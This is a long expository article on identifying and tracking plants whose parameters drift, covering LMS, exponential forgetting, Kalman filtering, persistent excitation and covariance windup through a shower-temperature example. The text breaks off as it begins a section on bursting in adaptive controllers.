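# Tracking a System That Changes Faster Than It Can Be Identified

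## Identifying a system that keeps changing

System identification means building a mathematical model of a system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. Engineers call the system the plant, whether it is a boiler, an aircraft, a radio channel or a national economy. They use identification when nobody can derive the plant's behaviour from first principles, or when they know the form of the equations but not the numbers in them. In adaptive control, the controller estimates the plant's behaviour while running it and adjusts its own settings as the estimates change.

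Many plants change while the data are being collected, although the elementary theory assumes that they stay the same. An aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, and a radio channel shifts as the person holding the phone walks. Old measurements then describe the plant as it used to be, and there are few measurements of the plant as it is now. Since the 1960s, researchers in control, signal processing and statistics have studied how fast a plant can change before estimation or control breaks down. The question has recently come up again in the claim that an economy run by self-modifying AI would change too fast for anyone to learn.

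### A shower as a plant

Someone running a bath in an unfamiliar bathroom faces a small version of this problem. The plant is the boiler, pipes and tap. The bather sets the input, which is the tap's position, and feels the output, which is the water's temperature. Suppose the water is *a* degrees when the tap is at zero, and each notch adds *b* degrees. The parameters *a* and *b* determine how the plant responds, and the bather does not know them. If *a* is 15 and *b* is 5, notch 5 gives water at 40 degrees.

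Skin senses temperature imprecisely, and the water temperature fluctuates whenever somebody runs a tap downstairs. Disturbances like these, which affect the measured output but are not in the model, are called noise. An estimator is a rule that uses the record of tap positions and felt temperatures to guess *a* and *b*.

Feedback means using that record to choose the next input. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, defines it broadly: at each moment the input may be any function of the outputs observed so far, and a feedback law is a sequence of such functions. The definition covers a bather who turns the tap up when the water feels cold, and one who calculates *a* and *b* to find the right notch. A proof that no feedback law can control a given plant therefore rules out every scheme, simple or elaborate, that uses only past observations.

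Turning the tap up when the water is cold and down when it is hot requires no knowledge of the parameters, and it is often enough. It goes wrong when the boiler's behaviour changes. In winter the supply is colder, which lowers *a*, and limescale in the heater lowers *b*, so corrections that were about right in July are now too small. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes the adaptive solution as a supplementary loop added to the ordinary one that adjusts the tap. The supplementary loop adjusts the rule for adjusting the tap.

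### The working model

Much of the theory rests on one equation. In the notation of Jin, Zheng and Guo (2026), in *Momentum LMS Theory beyond Stationarity*, it reads

yₖ₊₁ = φₖᵀθₖ + vₖ₊₁

where k counts observations, y is the output and v is the noise. The vector θ holds the parameters. The vector φ, called the regressor, holds the measured quantities that multiply them. For the shower, θ is the pair (*a*, *b*) and φ is the pair (1, u), with u the notch, so that φᵀθ is just *a* + *b*u. The subscript on θ allows the parameters to take a new value at every step, and the change from one step to the next, θₖ − θₖ₋₁, is the drift.

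The equation has to be linear in the parameters, but the regressor may contain squares, products or earlier outputs. Jin and colleagues rewrite a broad class of nonlinear systems as linear ones whose parameters vary. Apparent drift can therefore come from the model even when the plant never changes, because a simple linear model needs different parameters in conditions where the plant responds differently.

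If θ is fixed, more data always help. The average of n independent readings has 1/n of the variance of a single reading, so averaging a hundred readings with a typical error of 1 degree gives the temperature at a given notch to within about 0.1 degree. Bruce, Goel and Bernstein (2020), in *Convergence and Consistency of Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting*, prove a general result of this kind for recursive least squares, which updates its parameter estimates at each new observation to minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. They give conditions under which the estimates converge to the true parameters when the noise is uncorrelated with the regressor and the regressor varies enough.

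If the temperature at that notch slides by 0.1 degree from each reading to the next, the average of the last hundred readings still has a noise error of 0.1 degree, the error that comes from averaging a limited number of observations. But those readings are about fifty steps old on average, so the result also has a lag error, trailing the true temperature by about 5 degrees. Averaging only the last four readings gives a noise error of 0.5 degree and a lag error of 0.15 degree. *Online sparse Bayesian identification of nonlinear time-varying systems* (2026) states in its error analysis that if the parameters move by at most δ a step, an observation h steps old can be off by about hδ. Choosing how much of the past to keep therefore means trading noise error against lag error, and there is a separate theory of how to make that choice.

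More data do not remove the difficulty. Jin and colleagues bound the error of a simple gradient-based estimator by two terms. The first comes from the initial guess and decays exponentially, while the second is proportional to ν/μ + σ and remains however long the record grows. Here ν is the size of the drift, σ is the size of the noise, and μ is the step size, which sets how strongly the estimator reacts to each new error. The bound covers only this estimator, and another method might do better. Yousef and Sayed (2001), in *A Unified Approach to the Steady-State and Tracking Analyses of Adaptive Filters*, find the same structure across a family of estimators. The error relation for a moving plant is the relation for a fixed plant plus one term that depends on the variance of the drift.

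Both results need some assumption about how θ moves. Yousef and Sayed assume a random walk, in which the parameters make an independent random step each time. *Choosing an Adaptation Mechanism and Gain*, a manual page for MATLAB's system identification software, describes this model as the typical choice. Others assume only a bound on the size of each step. Regular change is easier to track. In *Delay-Enabled Adaptive Learning of Time-Varying Parameters* (2026), the estimator learns the rate of change along with the parameters, and its error vanishes if that rate is constant. If the rate varies, the error stays bounded but need not reach zero.

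### Data that carry enough information

A long record does not identify a system if the input never changes. Suppose the bather leaves the tap at notch 5 and always feels 40 degrees. The data fix only the sum *a* + 5*b*. Values of 15 and 5 for *a* and *b* fit perfectly, but so do 10 and 6, or 20 and 4. At notch 6, these three models give 45, 46 and 44 degrees.

Persistent excitation is the condition that excludes this. In words, the regressors must keep carrying information about every parameter within each window of some fixed length. Formally, there must be a window length N and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting point j,

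Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ ≥ αI, with the sum over i = j, …, j + N

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that in whatever direction one looks in the space of parameters, including mixtures such as "*a* up and *b* down", the window holds at least the amount α of information. The usual definition also puts an upper limit on the sum, which keeps the regressors from growing without bound.

If a bather takes two shower readings with the tap at notch 5 both times, the sum is a matrix with rows (2, 10) and (10, 50). Its determinant is zero, so no positive α satisfies the condition. With the tap at notch 4 and then notch 6, the rows are (2, 10) and (10, 52), the determinant is 4, and α can be as large as 0.07. A bather who alternates between these notches meets the condition only narrowly, because both settings are far from zero and *a* and *b* are still hard to tell apart.

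The more unknown parameters there are, the more varied the input must be. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, note that a single sine wave as input is enough to identify two parameters, while white noise, which contains all frequencies, can identify any number. They also prove that, for data without noise, the prediction error of recursive least squares goes to zero whether or not the regressors are persistently exciting. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the parameters are right. The bather who uses notch 5 every morning can correctly predict 40 degrees with the wrong *a* and *b*.

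Identifying a fixed plant does not require *every* window of data to be informative. Goel and colleagues give an example in which the regressor fades away, so excitation is not persistent, yet the estimator's uncertainty about a constant parameter still shrinks to zero. When the plant changes, old data become less useful. A bather who tried several notches on the tap in July learned little about where to set it in January. Successful control makes identification harder, because a bather who has found the right temperature leaves the tap alone and stops getting information about how it responds. If the estimator keeps discounting old data in the meantime, its measure of its own uncertainty can grow without limit, which engineers call covariance windup.

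The textbook condition is also poorly suited to random data. Jin and colleagues point out that its upper limit excludes even Gaussian signals, and that the condition is hard to verify even for bounded, independent random inputs. They use a weaker version that only requires a suitably scaled sum over each window to be large enough on average, given everything observed before that window.

### Three meanings of failure

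When somebody claims that a plant changes too fast to track, the claim can mean three different things.

A system can change too fast to identify in the sense that the estimator is too inaccurate for its user. This depends on the user's tolerance as much as on the plant, so the same estimator on the same plant can work for one user and fail for another. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) considers a classifier that must keep identifying the current operating regime of a drifting system, such as a wireless channel. The classification stays correct as long as the drift per step is below a threshold proportional to the cube of the margin, which is the distance to the point where the regime would change. Halving the margin therefore cuts the allowed drift to an eighth.

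"Faster than it can be identified" can also mean that tracking is useless, in that the estimator does no better than one that ignores recent data and uses, say, a long-run average. Suppose a boiler picks one of two water temperatures by the toss of a coin before each reading. Past readings show what the two temperatures are but don't help predict which comes next. A bather who relies on the latest reading has, noise aside, twice the mean square error of one who always assumes the midpoint. Yet if the temperatures are half a degree apart, the midpoint is only a quarter of a degree out, and the bather doesn't notice that tracking has failed.

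Or it can mean that the loop relying on the estimates becomes unstable. This can happen in the shower even with perfect measurements, because water takes time to travel from the tap to the showerhead and the bather always reacts to a temperature that is τ seconds old. *A Convex Solution of the H∞-Optimal Controller Synthesis Problem for Multi-Delay Systems* (2018) models a bather who turns the tap at a rate proportional to the gap between felt and desired temperature, and finds the loop often unstable when the delay is significant. By the standard criterion for that equation, the temperature settles only when gτ is below π/2, where g is the correction per second for each degree of gap. With a delay of ten seconds, a bather who corrects by more than about 0.16 degree per second for each degree of gap causes growing temperature swings.

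In one case from Guo's survey, tracking is useless but control still works. The state of the plant is multiplied at each step by one of two numbers, A₁ or A₂, and the controller cannot see which; it can only add an input afterwards. The choice is again a coin toss, so the past carries no information about the next multiplier. By Guo's criterion, the plant is stabilisable, meaning that some feedback law keeps the output bounded in mean square, exactly when A₁ and A₂ differ by less than 2. An input that cancels the average of the two multipliers leaves a remainder of half their difference, with a random sign, and if that half is below 1, the disturbances die out instead of building up. With multipliers of 1.2 and 2.8, either of which alone would make the state grow without bound, the remainder is 0.8.

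Theorems about drift differ in which of these failures they address. Bounds on tracking error, and on the smallest error any estimator can reach, concern accuracy. Regret bounds compare a learner's loss with that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight, so they come closest to measuring whether learning was worthwhile. Results on adaptive control and on plants that no feedback law can stabilise concern the control loop. As the coin-toss plant shows, an impossibility result about tracking does not carry over to control without a further argument.

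### Speed relative to observation

The working model doesn't refer to clock time, so the drift per observation depends on how often someone observes the system. A boiler that drifts steadily by 0.1 degree a minute moves 0.1 degree between observations if someone checks it every minute, and 6 degrees if they check it every hour. Random change accumulates more slowly because its steps partly cancel. The variance of a random walk grows in proportion to the time elapsed, which *Continuous-time state-space methods for delta-O-18 and delta-C-13* (2024) builds into its model of isotope records. The typical movement therefore grows only with the square root of time, so checking every hour instead of every minute multiplies it by about 8 rather than 60.

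The quality of each observation matters just as much. Kalata (1984), in *The Tracking Index*, showed that the best steady-state settings of a standard target tracker depend on a single index, which is proportional to the position uncertainty from the target's manoeuvring divided by that from the sensor. Blair (1992), in *Fixed-Gain, Two-Stage Estimators for Tracking Maneuvering Targets*, writes the index as T²σ_w/σ_v, where T is the time between measurements, σ_w the typical size of the target's random accelerations and σ_v the sensor's typical error. A fast aircraft tracked by a frequent, precise radar can have a lower index than a slow ship seen once an hour.

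Blair's simplest filter also applies to the boiler. Let Q be the variance of the drift between two readings and R the variance of the reading error. The best weight K to give each new reading solves K²/(1 − K) = Q/R, and the variance of the estimate's error just after a reading is KR. Suppose the water at a fixed notch wanders at random, typically by 0.1 degree in a second and by 1 degree in a hundred seconds. The error in tracking it then depends on the thermometer and how often it is read. A thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree, read every second, keeps the error near 0.3 degree. The same thermometer read every hundred seconds leaves an error of 0.8 degree just after a reading and 1.3 degrees just before the next. A thermometer with a typical error of 10 degrees, read every second, keeps the error at about 1.0 degree. This is roughly as good as reading the finer thermometer every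 hundred seconds, since a hundred of the poorer readings carry as much information as one of the better ones.

Taking more readings can make up for less accurate ones only if the errors of successive readings are independent. For example, if a thermometer always reads two degrees high, taking more readings does not reduce the error.

The interval between observations limits control as well as estimation. Guo considers a plant whose own motion is unknown, except that its rate of change stays below L times the size of the state, plus a constant. The controller observes the state every h seconds and holds its input constant in between. If Lh exceeds 7.53, then for every feedback law there is a plant in this class whose state grows without bound. If Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, a single feedback law can stabilise every plant in the class. Guo left the range in between open. The plant's dynamics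 do not change over time, so L limits how fast its state can grow on its own, not how fast its parameters change. But again only the product Lh matters, so a plant whose state can grow twice as fast meets the same condition if the controller samples it twice as often.

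## How much of the past to keep (1960–1995)

Balancing noise error against lag error requires an estimator with an adjustable memory. Ordinary recursive least squares does not allow this adjustment because it gives every observation the same weight, however old.

### Why ordinary least squares stops learning

Without the one-step offset in the output's index, the working model reads yₖ = φₖᵀθₖ + vₖ. Recursive estimators of θ share one form:

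θ̂ₖ = θ̂ₖ₋₁ + Kₖ(yₖ − φₖᵀθ̂ₖ₋₁)

The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between the new output and the one that follows from the old estimate. The gain Kₖ sets how far the estimate moves in response. In ordinary recursive least squares,

Kₖ = Pₖφₖ, with Pₖ⁻¹ = Pₖ₋₁⁻¹ + φₖφₖᵀ

According to *Adaptive Control*, the matrix P corresponds to the covariance of the error in the parameters if the noise is white, meaning uncorrelated from one reading to the next, and has variance 1. The inverse of P is a running total of information. Each observation adds to this total and nothing reduces it, so with informative data P shrinks towards zero, which makes the gain shrink too.

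If a bather leaves the tap at one notch and wants to know only the temperature there, φ is always 1, P is 1/k and the estimate is the average of all k readings. After a thousand readings, a new one moves the estimate by a thousandth of the prediction error. If a fault then lowers the water temperature by 5 degrees, the estimate is still 2.5 degrees too high after a thousand more readings. Albert and Sittler, whom Bruce and colleagues cite, titled their 1965 paper *A Method for Computing Least Squares Estimators that Keep Up with the Data*. Recursive least squares keeps up with the data by updating the estimate after each reading, but the estimate lags behind when the plant changes.

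### Holding the gain up

The simplest remedy is a constant step. Widrow and Hoff published the least mean squares algorithm, LMS, in 1960. It replaces P with a fixed number μ:

Kₖ = μφₖ

Each LMS update takes a small step down the slope of the squared prediction error, without an explicit model of how the parameters move. LMS also needs little computation. Niedźwiecki (2008), in *On 'cheap smoothing' opportunities in identification of time-varying systems*, counts 2n + 1 arithmetic operations per update for n parameters, against 2n² + 5n for least squares with forgetting. With a hundred parameters, that is 201 operations against 20,500.

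Exponential forgetting keeps least squares but discounts old data. The estimate minimizes the sum of λᵏ⁻ʲ(yⱼ − φⱼᵀθ)² over all past observations j, where the forgetting factor λ is slightly below 1. As *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation* (2022) shows, the only part of the algorithm that changes is the update of P:

Pₖ⁻¹ = λPₖ₋₁⁻¹ + φₖφₖᵀ

With a forgetting factor λ, the accumulated information loses a fraction 1 − λ at every step, so it levels off and the gain stays above zero. A reading that is 1/(1 − λ) steps old has about 37% of the weight of the newest one. *Choosing an Adaptation Mechanism and Gain* gives typical values of λ from 0.97 to 0.995, which correspond to memories of about 33 to 200 readings.

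Kalman's filter, which also dates from 1960, estimates the changing state of a system from noisy measurements. For identification, the parameters take the place of the state, and they follow a random walk θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + wₖ whose steps have covariance Q. With noise variance r, the equations are

Kₖ = Pₖ₋₁φₖ / (r + φₖᵀPₖ₋₁φₖ)

Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ − KₖφₖᵀPₖ₋₁ + Q

The subtracted term is the uncertainty that the new observation removes, and Q is the uncertainty that drift adds before the next one. With Q = 0 and r = 1, the filter is ordinary least squares again. If the noise and the steps are white and Gaussian, no other estimator has a smaller mean-square error. Stenlund and Gustafsson note in *Avoiding Windup in Recursive Parameter Estimation* that the filter is still the best linear estimator when the distributions are not Gaussian.

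Researchers disagree about what exponential forgetting assumes. It is equivalent to a Kalman filter in which the state grows by a factor of 1/√λ at each step. *AgileRate* (2024), a paper on interest rates in decentralised lending markets, uses this equivalence to justify a smaller λ when conditions change faster. In *Adaptive Tracking of Linear Time-Variant Systems by Extended RLS Algorithms* (1997), Haykin, Sayed and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar equivalence. They argued that the model describes a stationary plant, because the growth factor is constant and there are no random steps, and that it is wrong to think a forgetting factor enables least squares to track a changing system.

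Exponential forgetting weights readings exactly as one would to estimate a *fixed* parameter if each reading became noisier with age. At λ = 0.99, a reading a hundred steps old counts as though its noise variance were 2.7 times as large. Forgetting therefore treats out-of-date information as noisy. It does follow a moving parameter, because its gain never vanishes, but this model doesn't describe how the parameter moves.

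### The best memory for a random walk

The tradeoff between noise error and lag error takes a few lines to derive for a single parameter with φ = 1. In this case all three estimators settle to the same rule with a constant gain μ, which is the step size in LMS, 1 − λ in forgetting, and the steady value of K in the Kalman filter:

θ̂ₖ = θ̂ₖ₋₁ + μ(yₖ − θ̂ₖ₋₁)

Let q be the variance of the random walk's steps and let eₖ = θₖ − θ̂ₖ be the error. Substituting yₖ = θₖ + vₖ and θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + wₖ gives

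eₖ = (1 − μ)(eₖ₋₁ + wₖ) − μvₖ

The old error, the new step and the new noise are independent, so their variances add. In the steady state the error variance V is the same at every step, which means that V = (1 − μ)²(V + q) + μ²r. The solution is

V = [μ²r + (1 − μ)²q] / [μ(2 − μ)]

and for small μ it is close to

V ≈ μr/2 + q/(2μ)

As the gain increases, the noise term grows and the lag term shrinks. Setting the derivative r/2 − q/(2μ²) to zero gives the best gain, μ = √(q/r). The two terms are then equal and sum to V ≈ √(qr). The best memory length is 1/μ, or √(r/q) readings.

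When r = 1 and q = 0.0001, the parameter typically moves by 0.01 between readings, and each reading is off by about 1. The best gain is 0.01, the memory is 100 readings and the error variance is 0.01, a typical error of 0.1. If q = 0.01, the memory falls to 10 readings and the variance rises to about 0.1, a typical error of 0.32. Drift that is ten times as fast therefore shortens the best memory tenfold but makes the error only about three times as large. The second case is the boiler with a one-degree thermometer read every second, for which Blair's exact filter gave about 0.3.

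### From one parameter to many

Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976) did this kind of analysis for LMS filters with many weights, or parameters, in *Stationary and nonstationary learning characteristics of the LMS adaptive filter*. They measured performance by misadjustment, the extra mean-square error relative to that of the best possible filter. The misadjustment from noise is proportional to the speed of adaptation. In a simple case where the best weights follow a random process, the misadjustment from lag is inversely proportional to that speed. The two add, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, as in the scalar case.

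Both contributions are also proportional to the number of parameters. If n parameters drift independently and the regressors are uncorrelated with unit variance, the misadjustment at the best gain is about n√(q/r). At q/r = 0.0001, this is 1% for one parameter and 10% for ten. For a hundred, the formula gives 100%, which would double the mean-square prediction error, but the small-gain approximation no longer holds there. A plant with more unknown parameters is therefore harder to track even if each one drifts no faster.

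Macchi (1986), in *Optimization of adaptive identification for time-varying filters*, proved that the two errors of LMS are decoupled if the noise is independent of the regressors, even when successive regressors are correlated, as they usually are in practice. She also replaced the vague notion of "slow" variation with the ratio of the power of the "variation noise" φᵀw to the power of the ordinary noise. The variation noise is the part of the output that comes from the latest change in the parameters. Engineers call the square root of this ratio the degree of nonstationarity.

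For one parameter with φ = 1, the ratio of the parameter's typical change between readings to the typical reading error is √(q/r). When drift is slow, this ratio is also the best gain and the reciprocal of the best memory length. It plays the same role for parameters as Kalata's tracking index does for targets. When it is far below 1, the noise in a single reading hides each change, so averaging many readings is worthwhile. When it is above 1, the parameter typically moves more between readings than the error in a reading, so remembering more than the last one or two readings helps little.

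The survey that Ljung and Gunnarsson published in 1990, *Adaptation and tracking in system identification*, brought the estimators under one formula. For slow drift and a small gain, many trackers behave like

θ̂ₖ = θ̂ₖ₋₁ + μAφₖ(yₖ − φₖᵀθ̂ₖ₋₁)

where A is a constant matrix that differs from one tracker to another. Nazin and Ljung (2002), in *Asymptotically Optimal Smoothing of Averaged LMS for Regression Parameter Tracking*, credit the survey with the equation for the resulting error covariance V. With Φ for the average of φφᵀ, it is approximately

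AΦV + VΦAᵀ = μrAΦAᵀ + Q/μ

Setting A and Φ to 1 gives back the scalar result. Minimizing the error over A shows that an estimator with a symmetric matrix A is optimal when the drift covariance is μ²rAΦA. In the table, s is the average power of the regressors along one direction in parameter space (an eigenvalue of Φ), and κ is √(q/r). The matrices and lags are Niedźwiecki's.

| Estimator | Matrix A | Drift covariance it suits best | Lag along a direction with power s |
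|---|---|---|---|
| LMS | I | μ²rΦ | about 1/(μs) steps |
| Forgetting | Φ⁻¹ | (1 − λ)²rΦ⁻¹ | about 1/(1 − λ) steps |
| Kalman filter with Q = qI | Φ^(−1/2) | qI | about 1/(κ√s) steps |

LMS therefore suits parameters that move most in the directions where the regressors are strongest, and forgetting suits those that move most where the regressors are weakest. The Kalman filter with Q = qI suits drift that is equal in all directions. Haykin and colleagues report a general conclusion in the literature that LMS usually tracks better than least squares with forgetting, and attribute this to LMS not depending on a model. The table suggests, though, that each method implicitly assumes a model of the drift, and their own simulations are consistent with this. Forgetting beat LMS for one drift covariance and lost to it for another. In each case, a Kalman filter with the correct drift model did only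 marginally better than the better of the two, which they attribute to their choice of parameters.

The choice can make a large difference in the shower example. Suppose the bather alternates between notches 4 and 6, so that φ is (1, 4) or (1, 6). The two powers in Φ are then 26.96 and 0.037. With a gain of 0.01, LMS corrects an error in the temperature around notch 5 within about 3 steps, but takes about 2,700 steps to correct an error in how that temperature divides between *a* and *b*. The Kalman filter takes only about 27 times as long to correct the second error as the first, and with forgetting both take equally long.

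The difficulty disappears if the bather counts notches from 5. The regressor is then (1, −1) or (1, 1), both powers are 1, and the three estimators coincide. Widrow and colleagues likewise found that LMS comes near the theoretical limit of efficiency when the powers are equal or close, but that an algorithm based on Newton's method does much better when the largest power is more than about ten times the smallest.

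These formulas are approximations, and their early derivations were partly heuristic. Guo and Ljung (1995), in *Performance analysis of general tracking algorithms*, gave the whole family a firmer basis, with simple expressions for the error covariance and a way to calculate the approximation error. The expressions hold from the first observation, including before the estimator settles. Niedźwiecki notes that the rigorous results are consistent with the heuristic ones.

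### Steady drift and sudden jumps

A random walk has no preferred direction. If the parameter instead moves by the same amount d at every step, the lag becomes systematic. The average error obeys m = (1 − μ)(m + d), so m is about d/μ, and the mean-square error is about

μr/2 + d²/μ²

The mean-square error is smallest when the gain μ satisfies μ³ = 4d²/r. Lag then accounts for a third of the mean-square error and noise for the rest, and the root-mean-square error is about 1.09 times the cube root of rd. With r = 1 and a drift of d = 0.001, the best memory is about 63 readings and the root-mean-square error is about 0.11. With d = 0.01, the best memory is about 14 readings and the error is about 0.24. Making the drift ten times as fast slightly more than doubles the error.

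Niedźwiecki points out that lag arises partly because the estimate is needed at once. For steady drift, an exponentially weighted estimate made today is an unbiased estimate of the parameter λ/(1 − λ) steps ago, or 99 steps for λ = 0.99. Someone who can wait that long can treat it as an estimate of the earlier value, which removes most of the lag without adding noise. He calls this "cheap smoothing". It suits an analyst reconstructing last year's conditions, but not a controller that must act now.

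A plant's parameters can also change abruptly. Gunnarsson and Ljung (1989), in *Frequency domain tracking characteristics of adaptive algorithms*, derived error expressions for all three estimators that cover both slow drift and recovery from a jump. In the scalar case, a fraction 1 − μ of the error from the jump remains after each step, so 90% of it is gone after 22 readings at a gain μ of 0.1, but only after 229 at a gain of 0.01. A memory that is ideal for slow drift is therefore poor after a fault. Stenlund and Gustafsson combined their trackers with a detector that accumulates prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In their simulation, one parameter jumped at steps 30 and 75, and the detector raised an alarm one step after each jump. At each alarm they multiplied the relevant entry of P by ten, so that the estimate moved quickly for a while and then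 settled.

### Degradation without a cliff

None of these formulas contains a speed at which tracking suddenly fails, and the exact solution of the scalar case shows the same over a wide range of speeds. The errors below are for r = 1 and the best gain at each speed.

| Typical step of the parameter (√q) | Best gain | Memory, in readings | Typical error just after a reading | Typical error just before the next |
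|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | about 10 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.995 | 10 |

Just after a reading, the error never exceeds that reading's noise, because the estimator can always ignore earlier readings and use the latest value. Just before the next reading, the error grows without limit as the parameter's steps get larger, but the growth is gradual and eventually only proportional to the size of the steps.

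The growth has no limit only because a random walk can wander arbitrarily far, and many real parameters stay within a range. Suppose that at each step the parameter keeps a fraction *a* of its distance from a central value and adds a random step, with r = 1 as before and the parameter's overall standard deviation fixed at 0.5. A smaller *a* then means faster change. The Kalman filter for this model predicts the next value with a typical error of 0.25 when *a* = 0.99, 0.40 when *a* = 0.9, and 0.48 when *a* = 0.5. The error reaches its maximum of 0.5, the parameter's own standard deviation, at *a* = 0, where each value is unrelated to the last and the filter always predicts the central value.

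A constant-gain estimator can reach the same ceiling only with the right gain. For fresh draws the best gain is close to zero, which means a very long memory, even though the parameter is changing as fast as it can. With a gain of 0.5, the typical error is 0.82, considerably worse than ignoring the data and using the long-run average. The bather who relied on the coin-toss boiler's latest reading made the same mistake. A shorter memory helps track change only when recent values help predict the next one.

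### When nobody knows how fast the drift is

The formula for the best memory depends on q and r, which users rarely know. Stenlund and Gustafsson consider it unrealistic for the designer's Q to equal the true one. They write that users often choose Q to get a suitable speed of response, and that P then no longer measures uncertainty. Niedźwiecki considers the conditions that make the Kalman filter optimal "rather naive, from the practical viewpoint". He treats κ as a tuning parameter, like the step size in LMS or the forgetting factor. When the conditions fail, he regards the Kalman filter as no more appropriate than the methods that use those parameters.

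Estimating q from data takes far longer than tracking the parameter. If r = 1 is known exactly, q = 0.0001, and the readings are averaged in blocks of 173, the difference between neighbouring block averages has a variance of about 0.023, half from noise and half from drift. Estimating this variance to within roughly 20%, and therefore q to within roughly 40%, takes fifty such differences, or almost 9,000 readings. That is nearly ninety times the best memory length for tracking the parameter. If q also changes over that time, tracking it is a second problem that needs a much longer memory.

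The estimate of q can be rough. For a random walk, a gain *c* times the best one multiplies the error variance by (c + 1/c)/2. A gain twice too large or twice too small therefore raises the variance by 25%, and because the best gain depends on the square root of q, a fourfold error in q has this effect. Under steady drift, a memory twice as long as the best raises the mean-square error by about 67% and a memory half as long raises it by about 42%, so it is safer to err towards a short memory.

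An unnoticed change in the speed of drift is the greater danger. If q rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 while the gain stays at 0.01, the error variance settles at about 0.5, five times that of a retuned estimator.

The prediction errors give some indication of whether the memory is the wrong length. In a well-tuned Kalman filter they are uncorrelated. If the memory is too long, the estimate lags behind the system and the errors tend to keep the same sign for several steps. If it is too short, the estimate follows the noise and the errors tend to alternate in sign. The size of the errors alone is a poor guide, because large errors can come from faster drift, which calls for a shorter memory, or from noisier readings, which call for a longer one.

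Methods that adjust the memory automatically go back at least to 1981, when Fortescue, Kershenbaum and Ydstie published a self-tuning regulator with a variable forgetting factor. *AgileRate* describes a later rule, by Paleologu and co-workers, which tunes λ until the error left after each update matches the noise variance r. The rule needs a good value for r. It also adds computation, which *Reconfigurable Structures for Direct Equalisation in Mobile Receivers* (2014) gives as the reason such methods are not widely used for equalisation in mobile receivers. The best λ there varies over time, but the computation needed by variable-λ algorithms grows with the cube of the filter's length.

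Covariance windup also does not arise in the scalar case, because with φ = 1 every reading replaces some of the information that forgetting discards. With several parameters, the readings may not replace it.

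## Covariance windup and its remedies (1973–2026)

When new readings stop replacing the information that forgetting discards, P grows without limit. This became a practical problem once engineers put estimators inside controllers. The regulator in Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark's *On Self Tuning Regulators* (1973) estimates the plant's parameters by recursive least squares and computes each input as though the latest estimates were exact. They showed that if the estimates converge and the model has a suitable structure, the regulator settles on the control law that a designer who knew the parameters would use to minimize output variance.

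That result assumes constant parameters. A self-tuning regulator needs forgetting to follow a changing plant. But the better it controls the plant, the less information its data contain about how the plant responds, while forgetting continues at the same rate.

### How P grows

Engineers call P⁻¹ the information matrix. Exponential forgetting multiplies it by λ at each step before adding φφᵀ for the new reading. If the regressor φ is zero, the reading adds nothing, and

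Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁/λ

Without new information, P grows by a factor of about 7.5 in 100 steps and about 24,000 in 500 when λ = 0.98. It grows by a factor of about 2.7 per memory length, so a shorter memory makes windup faster. With λ = 0.9, P grows about as much in 19 steps as it does in 100 with λ = 0.98. A plant that changes quickly calls for a short memory, so it also needs informative data more often.

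Short memories also make informative data harder to obtain. Stotsky (2025), in *RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates*, notes that over a window much shorter than one cycle, a slow sine wave looks like a straight line and a slow cosine looks like a constant. An estimator that must tell these apart has a nearly singular information matrix, which inflates the variance of its estimates. He proposes discounting recent data quickly and more distant data slowly, so the older readings keep the matrix well conditioned.

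The regressor is rarely exactly zero. If we again count notches from 5 in the shower example, φ is (1, z), where z is the tap's position relative to notch 5. The two parameters are the temperature at notch 5 and the slope *b*, which is 5 degrees per notch. Suppose the noise variance is 1, λ is 0.98, and the bather has been alternating between notches 4 and 6, so both diagonal entries of P are about 0.02. The bather now leaves the tap at notch 5, so z is 0. Each reading still gives information about the temperature at notch 5, so that entry stays at 0.02, but none gives information about the slope, whose entry rises to 0.15 after 100 readings and to about 490 after 500.

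Nothing looks wrong at this point, because with z at 0 the slope has no effect on the predicted temperature. The trouble starts when the tap moves slightly. If p is the slope's entry in P, the slope estimate changes by

zp/(1 + z²p)

times the prediction error. Suppose the bather nudges the tap by a tenth of a notch and the next reading is 1 degree too low because of noise. With p at 0.02, the slope estimate falls by 0.002. With p at 490, it falls by 8.3, from 5 to −3.3, which means that opening the tap would cool the water.

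A larger move would have done less harm. If the bather turns the tap by a whole notch, the same noise shifts the slope estimate by about 1 degree per notch. The shift is largest when z = 1/√p, here about a twentieth of a notch, where each degree of noise shifts the estimate by √p/2, or 11 degrees per notch. Such a small move changes the water temperature by much less than the noise does, but the estimator attributes nearly half of the prediction error to the slope.

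### Windup in some directions only

In the shower example, one entry of P exploded while the other did not change. More generally, P grows along the combinations of parameters about which the data give no information, which engineers call the unexcited directions. Goel and colleagues give an example in which the regressor consists of the last two inputs. The input is a sum of three sine waves for 2,500 steps and then stays at 1. A constant input gives information about the sum of the two parameters but none about their difference. With λ = 0.9, the information about the difference decays to zero. P therefore grows in that direction by a factor of about 38,000 every 100 steps, while the estimator keeps learning about the sum.

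They also prove that, for a fixed λ below 1, the information matrix stays between two positive bounds if and only if the regressors are persistently exciting. But the bounds may be too wide to be useful. Suppose the bather makes independent random corrections to the tap, typically of 0.02 notch. These corrections satisfy the condition on average, and the slope's entry in P levels off at about 50 instead of growing forever. The typical error in the estimated slope is then about 5 degrees per notch, as large as the slope itself.

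### Bursting

Adaptive controllers had puzzled their users by running smoothly for a long time, producing violent swings for no visible reason, and then calming down again. Brian Anderson's 1985 paper *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* explained this behaviour as a cycle with four phases.

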